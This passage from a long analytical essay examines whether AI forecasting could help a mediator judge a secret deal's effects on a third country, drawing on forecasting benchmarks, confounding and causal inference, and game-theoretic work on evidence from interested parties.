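Outside ForecastBench, the evidence on whether AI can beat a market is mixed. According to Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* tested an AI system on US Federal Reserve decisions and found that it matched the market but didn't beat it. According to its explanations, the system had relied heavily on trackers based on market prices. FutureSearch bets where its AI disagrees with the market, and reported a gain of about 6% on $100,000 between June and early September 2026. That is a short record, and companies have less reason to publicise losses than gains.

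The test by Li, Li and Cong is more relevant to questions with no market price. They gave six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without prices or a search tool. On questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Giving every question the same probability, equal to the share that resolved yes, would have scored about 0.216, so the models' error was only 11% to 15% smaller than this baseline's. Search would probably help, and newer models may do better. Scores on geopolitics questions ranged from 0.102 to 0.229, but with at most 34 questions per model, much of that range could be chance.

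### Forecasting the effects of a secret draft

Nobody outside the talks has seen the draft deal between A and B, so nobody is betting on it. News searches will find C's defence budget and its past quarrels with A, but no reports on how C's government views the draft.

Unlike a tournament entrant, the mediator has the text of the deal and whatever A and B have said in confidence. This information could make up for some of the missing news, but the tests above didn't measure how much it helps.

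Searching for information could also expose a secret deal. The maker of the bot that won Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament says the bot uses several outside search and AI services. If the mediator did the same, a query about what C would do if A withdrew six divisions from B's border would reveal the deal to whoever ran the service. To prevent this, the mediator would need private copies of the models and the material they search.

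Another problem is that tournaments reward forecasters for favoring the status quo. In its prompt, Metaculus tells models that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. In the spring tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved no. But A and B are signing a deal to change the status quo. As with alliances, a system that leans toward "no change" can have an excellent record and still miss the response that matters to C.

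People who study forecasting also have doubts about AI's accuracy on this kind of question. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey by the institute in which many respondents said that AI does well on weather, sports and finance but struggles with geopolitical judgement, where data are sparse. They gave these opinions in early 2026 or before, and AI has improved since.

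### Following a war day by day

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested geopolitical judgement directly. They chose 11 moments in the Middle East war that began in February 2026, after the models' training had ended. They gave several models the news published up to each moment and asked for probabilities on a total of 42 questions. They then compared the answers with what had happened by the time of writing, at least a week later.

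The models were more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on politics involving many actors. They could often predict the effects of a disruption to oil supplies, but were less consistent in judging what leaders were signalling to one another. This suggests that the mediator's forecasts of C's lost orders deserve more trust than its forecasts of whether C will turn to D.

On 27 February, the day before the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, all the models flagged that strikes might be imminent. But on a separate question about whether the United States might put sanctions or diplomacy first, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, citing reports of progress at talks in Geneva, gave a much higher probability than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. A mediator that asked only one of these questions could be misled. It should ask about the same event in several ways and check that the answers are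 consistent.

The study covers a single war, and its conclusions are based mainly on the researchers' interpretation of the models' reasoning. The researchers didn't intend the questions as a benchmark, partly because an event that hadn't happened after a week might still happen later.

As the war went on, the models also moved from expecting quick containment to describing a longer conflict. A mediator would need to revise its forecasts in the same way, because talks last for months and new evidence keeps arriving. Suppose it puts the risk of a border war at 10%, and C then calls up its reservists, which is four times as likely if a war is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, and the risk to about 31%. A system that moved only to 15% would be underreacting. Li, Li and Zhou cite an earlier study, EvolveCast, which found that models usually revise their forecasts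 too little, and inconsistently.

Markets can also overreact to news, and a system that relies on market prices would overreact with them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung toward the view that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Good Judgment says its superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right.

### Long delays

A deal can take years to harm outsiders. Israel invaded Lebanon more than three years after signing its peace treaty with Egypt. The Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, covers about four months, so it doesn't test forecasts that far ahead.

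Each dataset question in ForecastBench has eight deadlines, from 7 days to 10 years ahead. But the first round was in July 2024 and no deadline falls between one and three years, so nobody can score a forecast longer than one year until July 2027.

Evidence on human forecasters is also limited. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Skilled forecasters can therefore predict events further ahead, but 300 days is still less than a year.

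For longer periods, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, cites only one encouraging study, which examined human forecasts up to 25 years ahead. Philip Tetlock and colleagues assessed predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders. Since expertise can help with forecasts decades ahead on one subject but not another, a mediator couldn't assume that AI forecasts about C's army and C's alliances would be equally reliable.

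### Rare disasters

Most deals probably don't lead to a war, so a mediator's most important forecasts will often be small probabilities. Brier scores are poor at checking these. Suppose a certain kind of deal leads to war 2% of the time. A forecaster who always says 2% gets an average score of 0.0196, and one who always says 0%, wrongly telling outsiders there is no risk of war, gets 0.0200. The difference is a fiftieth of the gap between GPT-4.5's score and the superforecasters' score in 2025.

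Checking calibration requires many cases. Suppose a system estimates a 2% risk of war for each of 100 unrelated deals, and the true risk is 4%. There is still almost a one-in-four chance that no more than two wars will follow, in which case the system would look well calibrated or even seem to overestimate the risk. No mediator is likely to handle 100 comparable treaties in a reasonable time.

Metaculus's logarithmic score penalizes such mistakes more heavily, but this makes its averages sensitive to single events. If the bots give an event a 1% chance, the professionals give it 2% and it happens, the bots lose 69 points. Over 99 questions, the number the professionals answered in spring 2026, that would lower the bots' average by 0.7 points, more than twice the gap in the summer tournament. Near-equal averages on ordinary questions therefore don't show that bots are as good as professionals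 at judging small risks.

Forecasting errors can also be correlated. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI year after year. Some experts attribute this to one large mistake that affected many related questions. Others suspect that starting from historical base rates works badly when a field changes quickly. The mediator could have either problem if the deal between A and B disrupted the whole region.

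### Leakage in tests on past deals

Testing the mediator on new treaties would take decades, so a developer might use old ones. The developer could give it the draft of the 1979 treaty between Egypt and Israel and ask what would happen to Lebanon. But, as with GPT-4's simulation of the First World War, a correct answer may come from training data that describes what happened, a problem researchers call leakage. Li, Li and Zhou cite work showing that telling a model to pretend it has no information about what happened doesn't make it forecast like a model that has none.

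Leakage can also affect recent tests. Li, Li and Cong treat everything that resolved from 30 June 2025 onward as new to their Claude models. But their paper lists training cutoffs of July 2025 for Sonnet 4.5, August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6, so the training data for those three models could include some of the outcomes. Leakage probably doesn't explain their results, because Opus 4.1 had the best score of the four and its training data ended in March 2025.

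A test on past events can favor a model whose training ended closer to the test dates, even if the model never saw the outcomes. FutureSearch found no sign that Claude Opus 5 knew the answers in such a test. But the model's training had ended closer to the test dates than that of some rivals, so it may have known recent news better and searched more effectively. A developer comparing two AI mediators would need to account for their training cutoff dates.

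Astral Codex Ten describes an ideal experiment in which researchers would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and then ask it to forecast them. For the 1979 treaty, this would require a model trained only on text written before April of that year. That model would have far less training text than a current system, so even a fair score might be a poor guide to the actual mediator's accuracy.

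## Predicting what a deal would cause

An AI system that predicts events as well as superforecasters do could still lead a mediator to approve a harmful deal. It might correctly predict how safe C will be if A and B sign and how safe C will be if they don't, but the difference between the two predictions might not be the deal's effect.

### Calm years and tense years

Suppose half of all years in a region are calm and half are tense. Rivals like A and B sign a deal in 80% of calm years and 20% of tense ones. C stays safe in 95% of calm years and 75% of tense ones, whether or not there is a deal, so the deal does nothing to C. In 200 such years, the record would look like this:

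| | Calm years | Tense years | Years in which C stays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal | 80 | 20 | 76 + 15 = 91 out of 100 |
| No deal | 20 | 80 | 19 + 60 = 79 out of 100 |

C is safe in 91% of years with a deal and 79% of years without one. The gap arises because deals are more common in calm years, which are safer for C anyway. Statisticians call it confounding when a third factor, here how calm the year is, affects both whether a deal is signed and whether C is safe.

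A forecaster who learned from this record would give C a 91% chance of staying safe in years with a deal and a 79% chance in other years. Those forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have a slightly better Brier score than always forecasting 85%, the overall average. But the mediator would be wrong to subtract one from the other and conclude that the deal raises C's chance of staying safe by 12 percentage points.

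Now suppose the deal actually lowers C's safety by 5 points, to 90% in calm years and 70% in tense ones. C is then safe in 86% of years with a deal and still in 79% of years without one, so the deal appears to help C even though it harms it.

In this example, the size of the error is

(0.8 − 0.2) × 20 points = 12 points

The first factor is how much more common calm is in years with a deal, and the second is how much safer C is in calm years. The error is large when the conditions that lead A and B to sign also strongly affect C.

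Betting markets have the same problem. In a conditional market, people bet on C's safety if A and B sign, and the bets are void if they don't. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, points out that even a perfect price in such a market gives the chance of an outcome if you observe the condition, which may differ from the chance if you bring the condition about. (Futarchy is the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies with the help of such markets.)

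A mediator can forecast what will happen to outsiders with a deal and without one, but only one of these outcomes will happen, so later events can't fully check both forecasts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) therefore distinguishes between being correct for conditions that can occur and being correct for conditions that nobody can observe.

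### What would remove the error

If the mediator knows what leads rivals to sign, it can compare cases in which those factors are the same. In the example, it would compare calm years that had a deal with calm years that didn't, do the same for tense years, and average the two differences. It would correctly find no effect in the first version and a loss of 5 points in the second.

But this works only if the mediator can measure tension accurately. Suppose it judges tension from newspapers and puts one year in five in the wrong group. When it compared years within each group, it would still find that a harmless deal made C about 9 points safer, so most of the original error would remain. The deal that makes C 5 points less safe would still seem to make it almost 4 points safer. And newspapers may not report some causes at all, such as a private decision by A's leader to stop threatening neighbours,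 which could lead to the deal and also make C safer.

In a natural experiment, something close to chance decides who gets the deal, so there is no need to list every cause. One parliament might ratify a treaty by a single vote while another rejects a similar treaty by the same margin. If a coin flip had decided the signing in the example, half the years with a deal would have been calm and half tense, and C would have been safe in 85% of years with or without a deal. Adão and colleagues' test of trade models relies on the same idea, using tariff changes unrelated to other events.

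In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies to Dynomight that basing the prices on randomly made decisions also solves the problem. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the option with the best forecast may not reward honest forecasters, but a rule that gives every option some chance can reward them. A mediator that adopted such a rule would occasionally have to help with a deal it considered harmful. It also couldn't randomise whether the deal is signed, since A and B might sign without its help.

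There are also few treaties to learn from. Even if deals were assigned at random, a researcher would need about 900 cases with a deal and 900 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in safety from 85% to 80% at the usual significance level. The database behind the Ukraine-Russia simulator reportedly contains 374 peace agreements.

The third remedy is a causal model, a description of what affects what and how strongly. In the example, tension affects both signing and C's safety, and signing may also affect C's safety. To find the deal's effect, the mediator sets the deal to "signed" in the model, leaves tension unchanged, and calculates C's safety, then repeats the calculation with "not signed" and compares the results. The answer is right if the model is right, but a model that left out tension would reproduce the original mistake.

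The same idea can improve a mediator's questions to a language model. If the mediator asks how safe C will be if A and B don't sign, the answer may reasonably assume that relations between A and B have worsened. The mediator could instead describe today's situation in detail and ask what would happen if the mediator withdrew its help tomorrow for reasons unrelated to A, B or C. That keeps the level of tension the same in both scenarios.

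### Tests on published policy studies

Yanjie He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, tested four language models (GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) on effects that economists had already estimated. The questions came from 40 evaluations of policies such as minimum wages, gun laws and school reforms. Most were about which way an outcome would have changed without the policy. The rest were yes-or-no questions about the policy's effect, such as whether a higher minimum wage had reduced employment. Each model answered every question ten times under each of five prompts. Overall, the models were right 79.6% of the time.

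He also sorted the findings by whether an informed layperson would have expected them. One counter-intuitive finding is that when Israeli daycare centres began fining parents for late pickups, more parents came late.

| Type of question | Cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 14 | 98.7% |
| Direction of change, intuitive finding | 13 | 68.2% |
| Direction of change, ambiguous finding | 5 | 72.9% |
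| Direction of change, counter-intuitive finding | 8 | 69% |

The overall figure overstates how well the models predict because, according to the paper's list of cases, the correct answer to every yes-or-no question was "no". A program that always answered "no" would have scored 100% on them. On questions about direction, where the models chose between increase, decrease and no significant change, they were right 69.3% of the time.

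The models did no worse on counter-intuitive findings than on intuitive ones, but prompting them to think step by step helped less on the counter-intuitive ones. Compared with a plain question, it raised accuracy by 26.7 points on intuitive findings and by only 13.8 points, to 83.8%, on counter-intuitive ones. He concludes that the models' first guess tends to anchor the reasoning that follows. The wording of the questions may also explain some of the errors. A model that knows the fines increased lateness has to answer "decrease", because the question is about a world without fines, and it may fail to make that switch.

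Taking the majority of ten answers raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive questions about direction only from 69% to 71.9%, so a model that was wrong once was usually wrong again. The choice of model mattered much more, with GPT-5.2 scoring 94.5% on these questions and GPT-4.1 scoring 43.2%.

The models had probably read about most of these studies, since He deliberately chose prominent ones. He found no relation between a study's citation count and the models' accuracy on it, and takes this as evidence against simple recall. But nearly all the studies are famous, so the comparison can't rule recall out. The test also has no results for GPT-6 Astra or other models from later in 2026.

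In *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test relevant to how a mediator would use precedents. They extracted 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers in economics and finance. In one task, models saw the result of one study and had to predict the result of a similar study in a different setting. For example, a model might be told that a higher subsidy increased insurance purchases in rural China, then asked what subsidies did in Massachusetts. The 19 models averaged 74.75%, not much better than the 70.12% they would have scored by copying the first result.

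When the two studies disagreed, average accuracy fell to 44.27%. On those questions, the models did 11.54 points better if they never saw the first study. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less easily misled and scored 80.6%. Models were also poor at recognising when a study had found no significant effect, averaging 19.16% accuracy. The papers date from 1991 to 2025, so many could have been in the models' training data.

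### Designing a study and forecasting a platform's changes

A mediator might want a language model to work out how to estimate an effect rather than guess it. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill using 744 published studies. The model reads about a policy and its setting, then proposes a method, groups to compare, and other factors to account for. A grader compares the proposal with what the original researchers did.

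The best model working alone, GPT-5.1, scored 0.578 out of 1. It chose the right statistical method 49.3% of the time, even though 42 of the 74 test studies (57%) used difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time in places with and without a policy. Shi and colleagues divided the work among several AI agents, including one that wrote and ran code on made-up data and one that criticised the results. This raised GPT-5.1's score to 0.665.

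To limit memorisation, the main test uses only papers published in 2025. Economists often circulate drafts long before publication, so some could still have been in the training data. The models are also fairly old. The scores don't measure how accurately the models would estimate an effect.

*No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test, based on five changes to the rules for user-written fact-checks on the Chinese social network Weibo. Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, and twelve people familiar with the feature each answered 40 questions about whether measures such as the number of submissions would rise, fall or stay about the same relative to the earlier trend. They used the announcement of each change and data from before it.

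| Forecaster | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 51.7% |
| People (average) | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 39.2% |

Always predicting a rise would have scored 40%. Astra's lead over the people is about seven questions, and all 40 questions concern the same five events, so the lead may not persist in a larger test. The events took place between 2023 and 2025, and Fan and colleagues do not report checking whether the models' training data described the consequences.

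They also say that the correct answers are associations, because other things on Weibo may have changed at the same time. As with the calm-year problem, a model could therefore earn a point for predicting a rise that the new rules didn't cause.

### Forecasting experiments before the results are out

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, avoids most of these problems. She gave models without internet access the plans economists had registered for their experiments before they had results. She then compared the models' forecasts with results that became public only after each model's training data ended. In 37 of the 39 papers she started with, the treatment was assigned at random, so the measured difference estimates its effect.

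GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much the outcome varies between people, so if incomes in a study had a standard deviation of 1,000, the error would be 53. Predicting the average effect found in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges did so about that often, and they were wider for effects that were harder to predict.

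Leakage is still possible if someone discussed results early. Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had appeared before, looked closely at papers with suspiciously exact forecasts, and asked the models to report any results they remembered. The models reported none for the 39 papers, though they recognised some of the papers she had excluded.

This is good evidence that language models can predict both events and effects. An earlier study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, also supports this. They asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects.

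But these experiments mostly measure what happens to the people who receive a treatment, whereas C receives no treatment and reacts to what A and B do. Vivalt's sample also contains relatively few harmful effects, which are the ones a screener has to catch. A low average error would do little to protect C if the largest errors were in predicting harm.

### Deals with surprising effects

The effects of deals on outsiders are often counter-intuitive. The FARC's ceasefire led to more killings of community leaders in its former strongholds, and peace with Egypt may have made it easier for Israel to invade Lebanon. A model that assumes peace makes neighbours safer has to reason its way to the opposite answer in such cases. Results reported by He suggest that step-by-step reasoning helps with counter-intuitive findings, but less than with intuitive ones. The findings tested were also well known,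 whereas a mediator would have to predict the effects of an unsigned deal, on which nobody has published a study.

A precedent can mislead the model too. If the mediator mentions that one past border withdrawal made a neighbour safer, the model may predict the same for C even when C's situation is different. Given Lee and colleagues' results, the mediator should ask the model for a forecast both before and after supplying the precedent. If the forecast changes a lot, the mediator should check whether the two cases are similar in the ways that matter, such as whether A can move its troops to the other border.

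### Adding causal models and data

A mediator could have a language model list things that might lead A and B to sign and also affect C, search archives for comparable cases, and draft a causal model for experts to criticise, instead of relying on the language model's opinion of the effect. Statistical software would then estimate the links for which data exist. A trade model could estimate C's lost sales, and records of past troop movements could show how often neighbours responded by arming. Troop movements are more common than treaties, so some links would be easier to estimate than the effect of a whole deal.

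Developers have begun to build systems of this kind. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou et al., 2026) describes an AI agent that estimates effects from data and uses a second component, a critic, to judge whether each estimate is satisfactory. Chou et al. tested the agent on artificial datasets with known answers and on a classic study of job training, in which a randomised experiment had found that training raised earnings by $1,794. Because that figure is well known, they had to make sure that the agent wasn't simply repeating it.

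This approach answers much of the objection because it makes the assumptions visible. If the causal model omits tension, C's experts can notice and object, which they couldn't do if they saw only a probability. But the job-training data covered many individual workers, and nobody has a comparable dataset of treaties. Some links in the model, such as whether A's leader secretly plans to attack C, would still depend on judgement.

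The mediator can at least calculate how large a hidden cause would have to be to overturn its estimate. Suppose it accounts for everything it can measure and finds that similar deals made outsiders 7 points safer. By the formula for the calm-year error, an unmeasured condition would account for all 7 points if it was 35 points more common in cases with a deal and made outsiders 20 points safer. C's experts may know of such a condition. They may know, for instance, that governments in the region tend to sign such deals just after a hostile general retires.

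## How interested parties distort the evidence

Most people who can give the mediator useful evidence have a stake in its decision. C's experts may be right about the retiring generals, but their government may also want to stop the deal, and any argument that makes the deal look more dangerous would help it do that.

| Source | What it knows | What it may want the mediator to believe |
|---|---|---|
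| A and B | Where their troops will go after the deal | That the deal harms nobody |
| C's government | What it fears and how it would respond | That the deal is very harmful, so that the mediator stops it or obtains concessions |
| Machine makers in B | What they would charge importers in A | That they will take few orders from C |
| Machine makers in C | Their costs and their other customers | That they will go bankrupt |
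| D, a possible protector of C | Whether it would fight for C | Whatever brings C closer to D |

The direction of the distortion isn't always obvious. C may exaggerate its fears to stop the deal, or hide them to avoid pressure from A, so the mediator can't correct for C's interests by discounting everything C says by a fixed fraction.

### Misleading with accurate figures

A party can mislead the mediator with accurate figures by choosing a convenient baseline. Suppose C's annual sales to A over the past five years were 80, 120, 100, 90 and 110 million, and everyone agrees that they will be 80 million a year after the deal. C's analysts compare that figure with the best year and report a loss of 40 million. A's analysts compare it with the worst year and report no loss. Compared with the five-year average, the loss is 20 million.

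Models give analysts more room to distort the evidence, because C's predicted loss depends heavily on the elasticity they choose. Consultants working for A can choose a low elasticity and consultants working for C a high one, and both can cite published estimates in support.

A party can also commission several studies and submit only the most favourable. Suppose the deal would really cost C 30 million, and A pays five consultants to estimate the loss. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 million. If A submits only the lowest of the five, it will average about 18 million. If C submits the highest of its own five, it will average about 42 million, and the midpoint between the two will average about 30 million. But if C can afford only one study, the midpoint will average about 24 million. A mediator that gave both sides' studies equal weight would still tend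 to favour the richer side.

The best-known evidence on forecasts by interested parties comes from public works. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. Almost nine in ten cost more than forecast, and the average overrun was 28%. They later found that new railways attracted, on average, about half the forecast passengers. Honest mistakes should go in both directions and shrink as forecasters learn, but cost forecasts did not improve over 70 years. The researchers concluded that promoters were deliberately making projects look better to get them approved.

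Other researchers dispute this. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking Fake News in a Post-truth Era*, object to measuring overruns from an early estimate, because governments often enlarge a project afterward. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls*, show that overruns can appear even if every forecaster is honest, because governments tend to approve the projects whose costs forecasters happened to underestimate.

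This selection effect would also apply to the mediator's decisions. Suppose every deal costs outsiders 20 million, and honest estimates are equally likely to be 10, 20 or 30 million. If the mediator allows only deals with an estimate of 20 million or less, the forecasts for those deals will average 15 million, but each will still cost outsiders 20 million. Someone who checked the forecasts afterwards might wrongly accuse A and B of cheating. Flyvbjerg's figures are therefore good evidence that forecasts used to win approval tend to be too favourable, but weaker evidence of how much of the error is deliberate.

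### Paid experts

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers clearer evidence of deliberate distortion, because the researchers could check the experts' reports. Gujarat required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed these arrangements for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

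Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. Some would also be hard for a mediator to copy, because a technician can remeasure the smoke from a chimney but nobody can measure what A's generals intend to do next year. The mediator can still avoid the original mistake by choosing the experts itself and paying them from a fund that A and B can't withdraw.

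### Evidence that arrives too late

Good evidence is of little use if negotiators receive it after settling the terms. The European Union (EU) opened trade talks with Mercosur, a South American bloc that includes Brazil and Argentina, in 1999. The European Commission, which negotiates for the EU, received a first study of the deal's likely economic, social and environmental effects in 2009 and started a second in 2017. Negotiators reached an agreement in June 2019, before the second study was complete.

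Five campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. In March 2021 she found that the Commission's failure to finish the study in time was maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2021). These were the only negotiations to finish without a final report since the EU introduced such studies. Fern, one of the groups that had complained, says in *EU Watchdog points to Commission "maladministration" in Mercosur sustainability debacle* (2021) that the Commission published the report ten days after the Ombudsman announced her finding.

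The finding concerns the Commission's duty and doesn't establish that anyone delayed the study on purpose, or that an earlier report would have changed the terms. But A and B could delay deliberately, for example by giving the mediator a finished draft the night before a summit, when any objection would embarrass two heads of government. An AI mediator could read the draft within minutes, but C's experts wouldn't have time to examine it, and nobody would have time to visit the border. The mediator could announce at the start of the talks that it will need, say, 30 days with the final text.

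### What people can say credibly when nobody can check

Economists have studied how much a decision-maker can learn from someone with different interests. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that most of their theories make one of two assumptions. Some assume that people can withhold facts but can't falsify them, as when a company chooses which genuine test results to publish. Others assume that people can say anything without penalty, which economists call cheap talk.

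Crawford and Sobel developed the standard theory of cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose C's loss from the deal is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 100, and only C knows it. The mediator wants C's compensation to equal the loss, but C wants 10 more.

The mediator can't simply ask C for the figure. If it believed whatever C said, C would add 10 to the true loss. If the mediator then subtracted 10 from every claim, C would add 20. No fixed correction would work, because C would adjust to it.

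C can still say credibly whether its loss is small or large. Suppose "small" means less than 30 and "large" means more than 30. If C says "small", the mediator assumes an average loss of 15 and arranges that much compensation. If C says "large", the mediator arranges 65. When C's loss is exactly 30, it wants 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it doesn't care which word it uses. It prefers 15 if its loss is any smaller and 65 if its loss is any larger. C therefore has no reason to lie, even though it wants more compensation than its actual loss.

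Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of teaching notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, derives the general pattern for this kind of example. If C wants b more than its loss, each range must be 4b wider than the one below it. Here b is 10, and the ranges are 30 and 70 wide. The number of ranges that fit between 0 and 100 depends on b:

| Extra compensation C wants | Largest number of ranges C can distinguish credibly |
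|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 25 or more | 1, so C's statements tell the mediator nothing |

The ranges are widest for the largest losses, so when C has a reason to exaggerate, its statements are least precise about serious harm, which the mediator most needs to measure. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that such ranges exist, and the theorem still holds.

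The situation is worse if a party wants the same decision whatever the facts. If A wants the mediator to let the deal through regardless of the harm to C, A will say the deal is harmless whether or not it is, so the mediator learns nothing from A's claim. The same is true of C if it wants the deal stopped whether or not it would be harmed.

Even such a party may answer a different question honestly. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products who wants the buyer to take either one. The seller gains by saying truthfully which is better, because this raises the chance of a sale, in the example from one half to two thirds. The mediator could likewise ask C whether it would rather change the tariff clause or the troop clause, and tell C that it will press for only one change. C then has a reason to name the clause that hurts it more, unless it thinks A would abandon the whole deal over one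 of the changes.

### How a little lying can undo a good rule

In theory, a mediator can encourage honesty by choosing carefully what to do with each answer. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested such a mediator on 144 people, mostly students.

Two players had to share 100 points. The computer told each player privately whether he was strong or weak. If they failed to agree, they fought, and only 70 points remained. A strong player took all 70 from a weak one, and two equally matched players got 35 each. The players first sent messages about their strength, either to each other or to a computer mediator. The mediator couldn't check the messages, but it followed a published rule. When strong and weak players were equally common, the rule was:

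| Messages | What the mediator did |
|---|---|
| Both "weak" | Proposed 50 each |
| One "strong", one "weak" | Proposed 70 for the strong player and 30 for the weak one five times in eight, and otherwise 50 each |
| Both "strong" | Proposed 50 each half the time, and otherwise walked out, so the players fought |

The risk of a walkout discourages weak players from claiming to be strong. The rule also keeps a strong player from knowing whether his opponent is weak or strong when the mediator proposes 50 points each. If he knew his opponent was weak, he would refuse, since he could win 70 by fighting.

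If everyone tells the truth, the opponent in that situation is strong with probability 4/7. Fighting then gives a strong player an average of (4/7 × 35) + (3/7 × 70) = 50 points, the same as the mediator offers, so he has no reason to refuse. The players reach peace 87.5% of the time.

If one weak player in ten claims to be strong, a strong player who receives the 50-point proposal is slightly more likely to be facing a weak opponent. Fighting then gives him about 50.3 points on average, so he gains only about 0.3 points by refusing. But if all strong players refuse, the chance of peace falls to about 53%.

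In the experiment, players were more honest with the mediator than with each other. Weak players admitted their weakness 57% of the time to the mediator and 31% of the time to their opponents. But the players reached peace no more often with the mediator (55% of the time) than without (57%). Results were similar when only a third of players were strong. Strong players who had told the truth rejected more than a third of the 50-point proposals.

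A mediator shouldn't choose a rule only because it gives the best results when everyone is honest. For the same game, Casella and colleagues describe a simpler rule that never hides the opponent's message. If everyone tells the truth, this rule should produce peace 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% under the original rule. A few lies would reduce the 80% only slightly, but under the original rule they could remove any reason for strong players to accept 50.

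The experiment had no outsiders, and the players had no documents to show. A mediator screening a deal would have some evidence besides the parties' statements. But the mediator's rule could have the same weakness if it worked only when A, B and C all reported honestly.

### When silence is evidence

When the mediator can verify documents, a party can withhold them but can't falsify them undetected. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't state false ones, and showed that a sceptical buyer can get him to reveal everything.

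Suppose A's army has a plan to move 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 divisions to C's border after the deal, with each number equally likely, and A can show the plan to the mediator or withhold it. If the number is 0, A will show the plan. The mediator therefore knows that a withheld plan involves at least 1 division, and would guess the average, 2.5. If the number is 1, A can lower that guess by showing the plan. A withheld plan then involves at least 2 divisions, with an average of 3, so A will also show the plan if the number is 2. By the same reasoning, A will show it if the number is 3, so the mediator can conclude that a withheld plan involves 4 divisions.

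This argument holds only if the mediator knows that a plan exists. Suppose there is a 50% chance that A hasn't made one yet, and that the mediator would guess 2 if it knew there was no plan. A mediator that hears nothing can't tell whether A is hiding a plan or has none, so its best guess is about 2.4. A now does better by withholding any plan with 3 or 4 divisions. Milgrom mentions that the buyer may not know how many facts the salesman has, but he doesn't analyse that case.

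Governments also have honest reasons for secrecy. A's plan might reveal weak points that C could attack, so A might withhold it even if no divisions were moving. If the mediator treated every refusal as an admission, it would stop harmless deals between cautious governments. It could instead ask for a narrower fact, such as the number of divisions that A will station within 100 kilometres of C.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one he has seen. If A holds 1,000 relevant documents and submits 20, the mediator should make the same assumption about the other 980. A human mediator may have to accept a selection because nobody on the staff can read 1,000 documents in a week. An AI mediator can ask for all of them, although A still controls the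 archive and could claim that only 400 exist.

Some evidence is convincing because it would be expensive for a dishonest party to produce. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* analyses legal systems that use such evidence, whose cost depends on how a person has behaved. It argues that evidence nobody can falsify is unlikely to be the best choice for such a system, even when it is available. A loses nothing by promising to keep troops away from C, but if it tears down the barracks near C's border, it loses much more if it plans to use them than if it doesn't. The mediator could therefore give the demolition more weight than a sworn statement.

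### Setting the parties against each other

An outsider has a reason to reveal whatever a negotiating party hides about the deal's harms. Courts rely on this kind of rivalry, and *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when it works. If the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed about the subject and the parties' aims, even a single party may reveal everything. If not, adding competing parties doesn't generally solve the problem. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the need for a knowledgeable and suspicious decision-maker.

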